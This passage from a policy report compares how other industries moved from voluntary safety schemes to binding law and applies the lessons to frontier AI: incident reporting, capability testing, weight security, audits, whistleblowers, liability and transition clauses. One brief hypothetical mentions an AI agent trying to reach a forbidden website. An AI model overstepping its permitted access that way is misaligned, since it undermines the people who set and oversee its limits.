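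In June 2009 the agency proposed to make four parts of the practice compulsory. BP objected that September, writing that the industry's voluntary programmes had been very successful. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The agency's successor published a rule less than six months later. It made all of API's practice mandatory, not just four parts, and gave companies until November 2011 to comply, about 19 months after the explosion. Co-regulation was this quick because the regulator could turn an existing industry document into law by referring to it.

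Moving quickly made regulation somewhat less independent of the industry. The presidential commission on the disaster said that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards. The new rule also let companies use their own qualified staff to audit their safety systems. A second rule in 2013 gave every worker the authority to stop a job that posed an imminent danger. It also required an accredited outside auditor to lead each audit, with the first due by June 2015. But companies still chose and paid their auditors, and API had founded the body that accredited them.

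The basic duty came 19 months after the explosion, and the outside audits five years after it. Illinois has chosen a similar order for AI, with its frontier law taking effect a year before the audits begin.

Nobody has shown convincingly how much the rules reduced accidents. American waters have had no spill as large as the one in 2010, before or since, so the absence of another is weak evidence that the rules worked. All the operators came under the rule at once, which leaves no similar companies to compare them with. Regulators also introduced new requirements for well design and for blowout preventers, the heavy valves meant to seal a well that goes out of control, so the effect of safety management is hard to isolate.

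Deepwater Horizon was already subject to permits, inspections and many technical regulations, so the disaster wasn't simply a failure of voluntary rules. Safety management was voluntary, but the regulator had too few inspectors and a conflict of interest, since it also collected revenue from the oil companies.

### Medicines

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. A 1906 law punished false labels and adulterated products, but only after they went on sale. The American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme in which its experts reviewed medicines that companies submitted. Its journal advertised only the medicines they had accepted, but companies that didn't need the association's approval could ignore the scheme.

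In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the medicine's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

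President Roosevelt signed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It immediately required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress acted this quickly partly because a bill to replace the 1906 law had been before it since 1933.

The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a weakness that nearly led to disaster. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly sent the application back for better evidence. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

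Congress responded in October 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for each new drug and tightening the rules for trials. It also required companies to prove that drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the scandal gave his stalled bill enough support to pass. After a disaster, legislators may therefore pass an existing bill that was written to address a different problem.

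Enforcing the effectiveness requirement produced unusually good evidence that it was needed. The FDA had experts review drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years, and neither competition nor professional reputation had removed them from the market.

Critics of FDA approval think the harm from delayed or missing drugs outweighs these benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 16 afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Others documented a "drug lag", in which Europeans received valuable medicines years before Americans. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law probably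 didn't cause the whole decline. But long trials and reviews certainly delayed some drugs that would have saved lives.

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the delay matters. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 drugs. Nineteen would save 300 lives a year each, and one would kill 8,000 people before doctors noticed. A one-year review that blocks the harmful drug saves 8,000 people, but 19 × 300 = 5,700 others die waiting for the good drugs. If the review takes two years, 11,400 die waiting, and the review does more harm than good.

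Regulators may also care too little about the harm caused by delays. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, journalists can find the victims and Congress can summon the officials responsible. People who die because a good drug is late usually don't know it would have saved them. In 1992 Congress tried to reduce the delays by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became considerably faster.

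Regulators commonly require approval before sale for products that can kill people. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compares nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing it against the technology's benefits. Developers then have to show that their products are safe enough. An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FDA, because a trial can test a drug for its particular use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The 8,000 deaths in the example would also be far too low for a model that could cause a catastrophe, which strengthens the case for accepting some delay.

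### What makes binding rules work

Making a practice compulsory doesn't ensure that companies follow it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared seven American programmes that protect sensitive data or dangerous sites. They identified four things that a programme needs:

- **A capable body in charge.** It needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff.
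- **Clear security requirements.** These can prescribe methods or set outcomes, and most programmes mix the two.
- **Verification.** Somebody has to check what companies actually do.
- **Enforcement.** Companies must lose something if they don't comply, such as money, a contract or their reputation.

Programmes that were weak in one of these areas tended to have more security gaps. Health data is the clearest example. HIPAA, a federal law, requires more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations to protect that data. In the law's early years the government mostly let them assess themselves, and when officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread non-compliance. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches increased.

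Defence contractors did little better under binding contracts. The Department of Defense let them certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The department now makes many of them pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. Some contractors failed to comply despite strong commercial reasons to do so, so a regulator should be reluctant to rely on AI developers' own statements, even if false statements are illegal.

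Outside checks can also fail. Card companies require shops and payment firms to follow a private security standard and to have their networks checked for weaknesses with approved scanning tools. Researchers found that some of these tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious problems still received certificates. Reviewers in another programme, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, couldn't keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services instead. An overloaded regulator may therefore have less control than it would under a simpler rule.

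Mitch and colleagues judge that government-enforced standards would best protect AI models from theft by foreign governments and would cost industry the most. But they found too little public data on security performance to determine which kind of programme protects best. Their study is much better evidence about why companies fail to comply than about how many attacks compliance prevents.

### A law that lapsed

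One of the seven programmes, which covered security at high-risk chemical sites, has since lost its legal force. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security authority over security at these sites, because terrorists could steal chemicals or release them near people's homes. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site. The programme set 18 security goals and let each site propose how to meet them, subject to official review.

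Congress had made the authority temporary, and it expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator's objection stopped the Senate from passing the extension quickly. The government could no longer inspect the sites or enforce their security plans, and could only encourage them to continue voluntarily. Mitch and colleagues reported that this was still the case in 2025.

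GAO found in 2020 that the department hadn't updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, so an expiry date could have given Congress a useful opportunity to improve the programme. But a law with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing. A legislature that wants regular reviews of an AI law could set dates for them and keep the duties in force until it votes to change them.

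Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, and Congress could end the chemical programme even more easily, by not renewing the law behind it. Binding law usually lasts longer than a pledge, but how long depends on how the legislature writes it.

### What the four cases have in common

The table gives the time from each disaster to the first enforceable duty that followed it. Later requirements often took much longer.

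| Sector | Earlier arrangement | Disaster | Time to an enforceable duty | Who wrote the detail | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voluntary industry standards from 1968 | Blackout, August 2003 | 3 years 10 months | Industry, with FERC's approval | Fewer outages from trees; overall effect disputed |
| Pipelines | Voluntary TSA guidelines | Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | 3 weeks; technical measures in 11 weeks | TSA, then operators' own plans with TSA's approval | Little public evidence |
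| Offshore drilling | Voluntary industry practice from 1993 | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | 1 year 7 months; outside audits after 5 years | Industry, then additions by the regulator | Unclear |
| Medicines | Ban on false labels; voluntary expert review | Poisonings, 1937 | About 8 months | Congress set the duty, the FDA the detail | Strong evidence that it removed ineffective drugs after 1962; also delayed useful ones |

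The speed of each change depended more on which legal powers, standards and drafts already existed than on the size of the disaster. TSA had emergency powers, the offshore regulator had an industry document and a draft rule, and Congress had a medicines bill. The electricity industry had standards and a draft law, but Congress still had to pass the law, and FERC then had to review more than 100 standards. A government that had none of these when an AI disaster occurred would probably take longer or write its rules in a hurry.

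These cases make voluntary schemes look worse than they are, because each is famous for a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 industries rely on voluntary schemes and five of them have a disaster within 20 years. Someone who studies only those five will find that every voluntary scheme failed, although only one in ten did. If binding law would have prevented one of the five disasters, it would have lowered the disaster rate from 10% to 8%, a difference that case studies of disasters can't show.

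Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate how well the laws worked. Legislatures act after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by better ones even if nobody changes anything. A fair comparison would start with every industry that had a voluntary scheme at some date, including those that never made the news, and would also follow similar industries under binding law. It would have to include carmakers, who kept their pledge on automatic braking, and Boeing, whose planes crashed despite a binding approval system.

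This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. Investigators of the 2003 blackout identified specific standards that companies had broken, and NERC had said for more than a decade that it needed the power to enforce them. The FDA found a thousand ineffective drugs by reviewing the whole market instead of waiting for another scandal. Such evidence shows what a voluntary scheme was failing to do in ordinary years. A government could therefore look for it in AI before a disaster, by checking how many developers follow the safety practices they already agree on.

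## Choosing an instrument for each safety practice

A government that wants developers to adopt a safety practice has to decide whether to ask for it or require it. Officials in Australia, Britain and the EU have published tests for making this choice. They wrote them with other industries in mind, but the tests are also useful for checking claims that AI companies can, or can't, regulate themselves.

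### Governments' own tests

The Office of Impact Analysis's *Australian Government Guide to Policy Impact Analysis* (2023) advises that self-regulation can work well if companies see the need for it and a breach would do the community little harm. Self-regulation isn't viable if companies have no incentive to follow their own rules, and it may alarm the public where a conflict of interest could threaten safety, as in healthcare or aviation. The guide also urges caution where earlier attempts to penalise breaches have failed. An older Australian handbook, summarised in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form*, listed a high-risk problem and a public need for the certainty of legal sanctions among the reasons to regulate directly.

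The Australian guide notes that governments often use prescriptive rules where the risk is high. This is difficult for frontier AI, where the risk may be very high but nobody yet knows what to prescribe. Australia's newer rules for officials, in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework* (2026), don't resolve the problem. Officials must consider at least one option other than regulation unless they can show that none is viable. The prime minister can waive the analysis for truly urgent and unforeseen events, which saves time but gives officials no guidance on how to respond.

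Britain's communications regulator looks mainly at companies' incentives. In *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), Ofcom adopted five questions for judging whether an industry scheme is likely to work:

- Do the companies have a shared interest in solving the problem?
- Would their likely solution serve the public?
- Would individual companies gain by staying out?
- Would companies that joined gain by cheating?
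- Can the industry set clear and simple objectives?

Two of these questions are about free riders, companies that benefit from a scheme's reputation without doing their share. Ofcom thinks a scheme may need sanctions if its members would gain by cheating, and a regulator with backstop powers can strengthen weak incentives. But none of the questions is directly about how much harm a failure would do. That omission matters much more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for broadband speeds.

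British mobile operators published a code in 2004 to restrict children's access to unsuitable content, and Ofcom found in 2008 that it was effective. The code covered all the relevant suppliers, and their interests matched the public's. Frontier developers would do worse by Ofcom's standards. They all want to avoid a disaster, but each can gain by spending less time on safety than its rivals, and some have stayed out of earlier schemes. Ofcom also thinks a scheme needs public confidence, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms hadn't done enough to prevent major damage, as The News International reports.

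In Ofcom's consultation, companies said that fast-changing technology favoured self-regulation because self-regulation is more flexible. Consumer groups said it called for more caution, and one warned that companies' incentives might change after a scheme began. Ofcom accepted the warning and recommended regular reviews. Incentives have since changed in this way in AI, where Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as competition grew.

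The EU's test was stricter. In their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), the European Parliament, Council and Commission ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, or where rules had to be uniform across the member states. The agreement required the companies taking part to be representative, though it didn't mention free riders by name. Any law that set up co-regulation also had to provide for what would happen if companies didn't comply.

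Taken literally, the 2003 test would probably have ruled out the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, since AI can affect fundamental rights and the EU wants uniform rules. But the three institutions signed a successor agreement in 2016. EDRi, a digital rights group, had complained that the draft of that agreement left out a compliance check that was in the 2003 text.

European officials rarely chose co-regulation or self-regulation over legislation. *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation* (Verbruggen, 2017) cites research showing that officials considered co-regulation in six of the Commission's first 70 impact assessments, from 2003 to 2005, and self-regulation in five. By 2008 they considered self-regulation in about a third of assessments but still seldom adopted it. Verbruggen thinks the reasons included politics between the EU's institutions and distrust of industry.

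All these tests give a government reasons to doubt that frontier developers can regulate themselves without legal support. They are less helpful for choosing an alternative, because the answers can differ between practices. For example, the answer to Ofcom's question about clear objectives is "yes" for reporting an incident within 15 days but "no" for testing a model thoroughly. A government therefore needs to apply the tests to each practice separately.

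### Combining the three judgments

One way to do this is to rate each practice from 1 to 3 on urgency, technical complexity and its need for independence.

- **Urgency** is 1 if little would be lost by waiting for a law to pass at the normal pace. It is 3 if serious harm could plausibly come first.
- **Technical complexity** is 1 if a legislator could write down the required conduct today. It is 3 if experts still disagree about what good conduct looks like.
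- **Need for independence** is 1 if outsiders can see how well a company does, or if the company itself suffers when it does badly. It is 3 if the company gains from a lenient answer that outsiders can't check.

A rating of 2 falls between these descriptions. The next table uses only high and low ratings, so anyone who rates a practice 2 should look at both rows it could belong to.

| Urgency | Complexity | Need for independence | Where to start | Why |
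|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Company policy | Companies have reasons to act, and there is time to notice if they don't |
| High | Low | Low | Joint pledge with a number and a date | It can start immediately, and outsiders can check it |
| Low | High | Low | Technical standard | Practitioners have time to learn what works |
| Low | Low | High | Specific rule | The legislature knows what to require and has time to pass it |
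| High | High | Low | Pledge to try methods and share results | Companies want the answer and need freedom to look for it |
| High | Low | High | Short specific rule, using emergency powers if they exist | The rule is quick to write, and companies have reason to break a pledge |
| Low | High | High | Co-regulation | Experts can work out the detail while the government builds a capable regulator |
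| High | High | High | Broad legal duty with outside checking, and a pledge until it starts | The duty doesn't have to wait for an agreed method |

The last row, which covers practices that are urgent, complex and in need of independent checking, is the hardest. A government has at least three plausible options for these practices, each with a serious weakness.

**A temporary rule** would bind companies quickly and expire after a year or two. The expiry date limits how long a bad rule lasts, but it doesn't make the rule easier to write well. The US pipeline regulator, for example, issued its emergency controls quickly but had to rewrite them a year later. Temporary rules make more sense for the simple parts of a complex practice, such as keeping test records or giving officials access to a model.

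**A pledge with a dated backstop** lets companies start immediately with their own methods, backed by a law that takes effect on a fixed date if they fall short. The threat is much more credible if the legislature has already passed the law. In 2024 the UK government was planning to make companies' voluntary AI safety commitments binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with industry, academics and civil society, urged the government to publish a clear timeline for any later bill. A government update in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Even with a credible backstop, companies judge their own work until the date arrives.

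**A broad legal duty with outside checking** would, for example, require companies to test their models properly and give a public body the power to examine how they did it. The Tony Blair Institute and its partners recommended something similar for Britain, in which the statute would set out principles and expert bodies would settle the technical details. They also suggested that ministers might hold interim powers until a permanent regulator existed. But even a short statute takes time to pass, and its checkers need time to learn the job.

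The broad duty is probably the best of the three because its weakness, slowness, is the easiest to fix. Companies can follow a pledge until the law takes effect, while the government hires and trains testers. The other weaknesses are harder to fix because a temporary rule can't supply missing scientific knowledge, and a pledge can't make a company's assessment of itself independent.

This conclusion depends on the law arriving reasonably soon and on officials learning to tell a good test from a bad one. Someone who doubts either should put more effort into the pledge.

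### Six practices rated

The ratings in this table are judgments, and a well-informed person could set many of them a point higher or lower. They are meant to show where disagreements about instruments come from.

| Practice | Urgency | Complexity | Need for independence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 1 | 3 | Specific rule |
| Publishing a safety policy | 1 | 1 | 2 | Disclosure law |
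| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 3 | 3 | 3 | Broad duty with outside testers, and a pledge until it starts |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | Duty to meet security goals, under a plan that officials approve |
| Outside audit | 2 | 2 | 3 | Co-regulation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 2 | 1 | 3 | Specific rule |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Incident reporting, weight security and outside audit all total 7 but need different instruments. A high complexity score is a reason to leave the method open, and a high independence score is a reason to involve someone outside the company, so one can't substitute for the other.

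### Incident reporting

Incidents are already happening, and a government can't learn from incidents it doesn't hear about, so urgency gets a 3. A legislature can easily state a deadline, a recipient and a penalty for not reporting. But a company may be the only one that knows about an incident, and it could lose customers if the incident became public, so the need for independence also gets a 3.

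These ratings support a short, specific rule, and California already has one. A national version could work the same way, requiring immediate reports of serious incidents and a regular count of minor ones. Without that division, the few serious incidents could be hard to find among the tens of thousands that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating.

A developer's lawyer might rate complexity as 2 because it isn't obvious what counts as an incident. For example, a company might not know whether it has to report an agent that tries to reach a forbidden website but fails. A regulator could answer such questions in guidance and update it as cases arise, so the choice would still be a rule. Admirers of aviation's confidential reporting might accept all the ratings but want the rule to protect people who make honest mistakes.

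### Publishing a safety policy

Most of the best-known frontier developers already publish a safety policy, so urgency gets only a 1. The duty to publish one is also simple, as long as the law lists the subjects a policy must cover without specifying what a good policy contains. The need for independence gets a 2 because anyone can see whether a company has published a policy, but outsiders can't easily see whether its staff follow it.

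If that 2 were a 1, company policy alone would be enough. A disclosure law is still worth having because it covers companies that would never volunteer and lets the government punish a company that lies about what it does. It would also place very little burden on responsible developers, since they would mostly be publishing what they publish now.

Supporters of self-regulation could reasonably score this practice 1 on every criterion and leave it to voluntary pledges, arguing that journalists and customers will notice a missing policy. Critics of California's law would object that the policy also has to be good, and judging that would raise complexity to 3 and make the practice much harder to regulate. It seems better to assess a policy's quality under testing, security and the other practices it describes.

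### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testing scores 3 on every criterion. Models are improving quickly, experts don't agree on how to test them, and a developer with a launch date benefits if its own tests find nothing alarming. Most customers wouldn't notice a poor test, and Ofcom considers statutory regulation particularly suitable where a problem is unlikely to affect companies' sales or reputations.

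A law could require developers to test each new model before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. They would choose the methods but have to keep full records, and testers chosen by a public body would repeat some of the tests. Until the law took effect, developers could promise to give government testers early access.

In Britain, AISI could do this testing. The Tony Blair Institute and its partners argued that AISI should remain a technical body without regulatory powers, because developers might trust it less if it could punish them. But a tester without powers can examine only what companies choose to show it. The government could give a separate regulator the power to demand access, and AISI could do the testing for that regulator.

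This choice depends on how much one distrusts the developer. If urgency and complexity stay at 3 but the need for independence drops to 1, the choice moves from a broad legal duty to a pledge to try methods and share the results. The experience of Boeing and of Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that bad results often go unreported when the company pays the people who find them, which is a reason against the lower rating. One case in favor of the lower rating is the model that OpenAI shelved because of its own tests.

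A rating of 2 would be a reasonable compromise. The legal duty would remain, but developers could choose their testers from an approved list. The main disagreement is about whether developers will keep accepting bad news about their own models when doing so becomes expensive. More evidence about how developers behave could settle it.

### Securing model weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, and the thief can remove the safeguards. A delay of a few years could be disastrous, so urgency gets a 3. Complexity gets a 2 because security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets, but less about protecting them in a company whose researchers need to use the weights every day.

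The need for independence also gets a 2. A developer has commercial reasons to guard its weights, which are among its most valuable property. But it can recover from losing a product, while the public might have to live with a dangerous model in the hands of a hostile government. The developer therefore has too little reason to spend as much on security as the public would want.

A law could set goals, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights and detecting attempts to steal them, and let each company propose a plan for officials to approve. The US pipeline regulator eventually adopted a similar design. Government experts could then try to break into each company's systems, to test the defences as well as the paperwork. They should keep the detailed results secret, unlike those of most other checks.

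Developers might rate the need for independence as 1 and ask the government for advice instead of supervision. An intelligence official who expects determined attacks by foreign states might rate it as 3. Supporters of openly released models would object instead that securing weights makes no sense once a company has published them. For them, the important decision is whether a model is safe to publish at all, which depends on capability testing.

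### Outside audit

An audit checks whether a company carries out its other safety practices, so its benefits are less direct, and there are too few auditors to start everywhere at once. Urgency therefore gets a 2. Complexity also gets a 2, because records are much easier to audit than tests for dangerous capabilities. Independence gets a 3, because it is the purpose of an outside audit.

Co-regulation suits this combination. A statute could require audits and direct a public body to license auditors, assign them, and supervise the experts who write the auditing standards. Auditors could begin with security and record-keeping, and take on harder judgments as the standards improve.

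Industry groups that complain about the lack of agreed standards would rate complexity as 3 and start later. The signatories of the White House accord, which leaves each company to find its own auditor, seem to see less need for independence. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International.

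### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often learn about a danger before an auditor or regulator does. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But a government also needs to hear from employees who want to keep their jobs and may know about more specific dangers.

The need for independence gets a 3 because a company can't make a very convincing promise not to punish people who report it. It would be judging its own treatment of someone who had just embarrassed it. Complexity gets a 1 because employment law has long dealt with retaliation, so a legislature can copy much of what it needs. Urgency gets a 2, partly because some laws already protect some employees.

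A specific rule is the obvious choice for protecting staff who report serious dangers. It could forbid retaliation, cancel any contract term that stops staff from reporting such dangers to a named public body, and let employees sue if the company punishes them. California's SB 53 already has protections of this kind, but they are aimed at staff whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team or an outside contractor could notice the same problem and have less protection.

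Companies might rate complexity as 2 because a report about safety can reveal trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Limiting the special protection to reports made to a secure public office would address most of this concern. But employees who went to the press after the office did nothing would not have that protection, so the law could allow wider disclosure after a fixed period.

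### Relying on liability instead

Some people think governments don't need a new instrument, because existing law already punishes careless companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that security laws would penalise companies that neglected the problem, according to The News International.

Liability handles technical complexity well because a court can decide afterwards whether a developer was careless. Judges are also more independent than an auditor hired by the company, and courts can apply liability without waiting for a legislature to act.

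Voluntary standards can make liability more effective. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that these standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. For example, no statute requires developers to follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. But an injured person's lawyer could cite a developer's failure to follow it as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care.

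A company can't always defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, the owners could say that most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found them at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. A developer that skipped a cheap and effective test might be found at fault for the same reason, even if every other developer had skipped it.

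Even so, a pledge isn't equivalent to a law. A court may decide that a voluntary standard requires more than reasonable care. Companies that fear lawsuits also have a reason to keep their standards weak. And a claimant has to find out what happened inside the company, which Kierans and colleagues admit is difficult because developers publish so little about their safety practices. They therefore want much better documentation, which a disclosure law could require.

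Safety advocates reply to Sacks that such laws apply only after the damage is done. This is a little unfair, since the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. But that prospect deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has $50 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance.

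- For the public, the precaution avoids 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth the cost.
- For the developer, which can't lose more than $50 billion, it avoids 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $250 million. The developer saves money by skipping it.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion at stake, or $400 billion if it thought it had only an even chance of losing in court.

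The nuclear industry faced the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for a radiological accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not reduce the possible harm, but they think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards if only certified developers qualified for it. The certifier would then need to be unusually independent. The cap would also weaken the deterrent further, unless the standards prevented more harm than the fear of lawsuits had.

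A more promising idea from nuclear law is that operators can be liable for harm that other people cause through theft or sabotage if the operators' own security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would give developers another reason to protect their model weights, since they could also be liable for harm a thief caused with them.

Liability is most useful for harms with a clear victim and damages the developer can pay. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can often find out whose agent it was, and a court can put a price on the damage. Liability is a poor main defence against a model that helps to start a pandemic, because the victims might never learn which model helped, and no developer could compensate them all.

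## Planning the move from voluntary commitments to law

A government that wants a pledge now and a law later has to plan how the law will replace the pledge. The plan also affects the pledge, because companies promise more when they expect a law.

### Why companies promise more when they expect a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter that knows legislation may follow if it refuses a voluntary measure. The polluter accepts if the measure costs no more than the probability of legislation multiplied by the cost of complying with that legislation.

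As an invented example, suppose that complying with a law would cost an AI developer 10. Voluntary effort, *a*, ranges from 0, which is no effort, to 1, which achieves everything the law would, and it costs 8*a*². Full voluntary effort therefore costs 8 rather than 10, because the company can choose its own methods. If the chance of a law is *p*, the company accepts any level of effort that costs no more than the law's expected cost, so 8*a*² ≤ 10*p*.

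| Chance of a law | Most the company would pay to avoid it | Highest effort it would accept | Expected effort if the government refuses the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If a law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, both sides prefer any pledge of effort between 0.40 and 0.71 to leaving the decision to the legislature. Segerson and Miceli found that the result depends partly on which side has more bargaining power. If the developers write the pledge, they can offer slightly more than 0.40, which costs them only about 1.3. An official who accepts their first draft may therefore give up more than two-fifths of the effort the developers would have agreed to.

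The threat of a law also has to last. If the chance of a law falls to 10 per cent after the company signs, keeping its promise costs 4 and avoids an expected cost of only 1, so the company would save money by breaking it. The company could even justify spending up to 3 on lobbying to bring the chance down that far.

The Trump administration probably weakened its own position by spending months trying to prevent state legislation before it asked developers to sign the September accord. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, written by a Republican, had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Developers therefore had little reason to fear that refusing a stricter accord would lead to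 a law.

Some evidence suggests that companies keep their promises better when regulators are watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Sites that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Sites with poor compliance records, where self-regulation was most needed, were less likely to follow through.

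They also found that sites were more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions. This complicates the economists' model, since a threat may lead companies to make bigger promises but keep them less well. But the sites that volunteered without a threat may simply have been more willing to improve. It seems safest for a government to back a pledge with routine inspection as well as the prospect of a law. Frontier developers currently face very little routine inspection.

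### Clauses that manage the change

A legislature can write deadlines for the change into the law itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs).

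That is very ambitious, since OSHA usually took years to write a standard even when Congress or a court set a timetable. If the Under Secretary were late, developers would still have to publish their frameworks on time. But the biggest developers would also need a licensed IVO, and no IVO could get a licence until the rules existed. Congress could fix this by letting qualified evaluators work under temporary licences.

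A trigger can also depend on what companies do. For example, outside testing could become mandatory only if a developer had released a model without it by a certain date. This rewards companies for keeping the pledge, but it leaves more room for dispute than a fixed start date, because companies can argue about whether a brief test counts.

Legislators who worry about bad rules can add an expiry date or a compulsory review. An earlier draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have required audits every six months and stopped states from regulating how companies build models. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Developers who wanted to keep the states out would have had a reason to support renewing the audits too. If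 Congress had done nothing, the states could have regulated again. By contrast, when Congress let its security law for chemical sites lapse, the sites' security plans became voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on reviews. The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, and the duties would stay in force in the meantime. The Under Secretary could also update the rules without asking Congress to amend the Act.

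However, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. If somebody learned to train an equally dangerous model with half as much computation, only Congress could bring it under the Act. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission's power to designate a dangerous model below the EU's threshold is a better design.

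A law can also encourage good practice by protecting companies from lawsuits, but this is risky. California's legislature dropped immunity for certified developers from SB 813. The June draft in Congress would have protected the auditors (IVOs) instead. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would be immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited.

Auditors may need some protection from liability, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a firm that had earned a modest fee. But a firm that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules give auditors a better incentive, which is to report weaknesses. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

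### California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in its May 2026 framework to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

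OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI could perhaps argue that it had promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them, although SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

The accusation shows one advantage of this kind of law. OpenAI's promise was specific enough for a small nonprofit to notice what was missing, and the attorney general could enforce it. But the penalty would be small, at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation.

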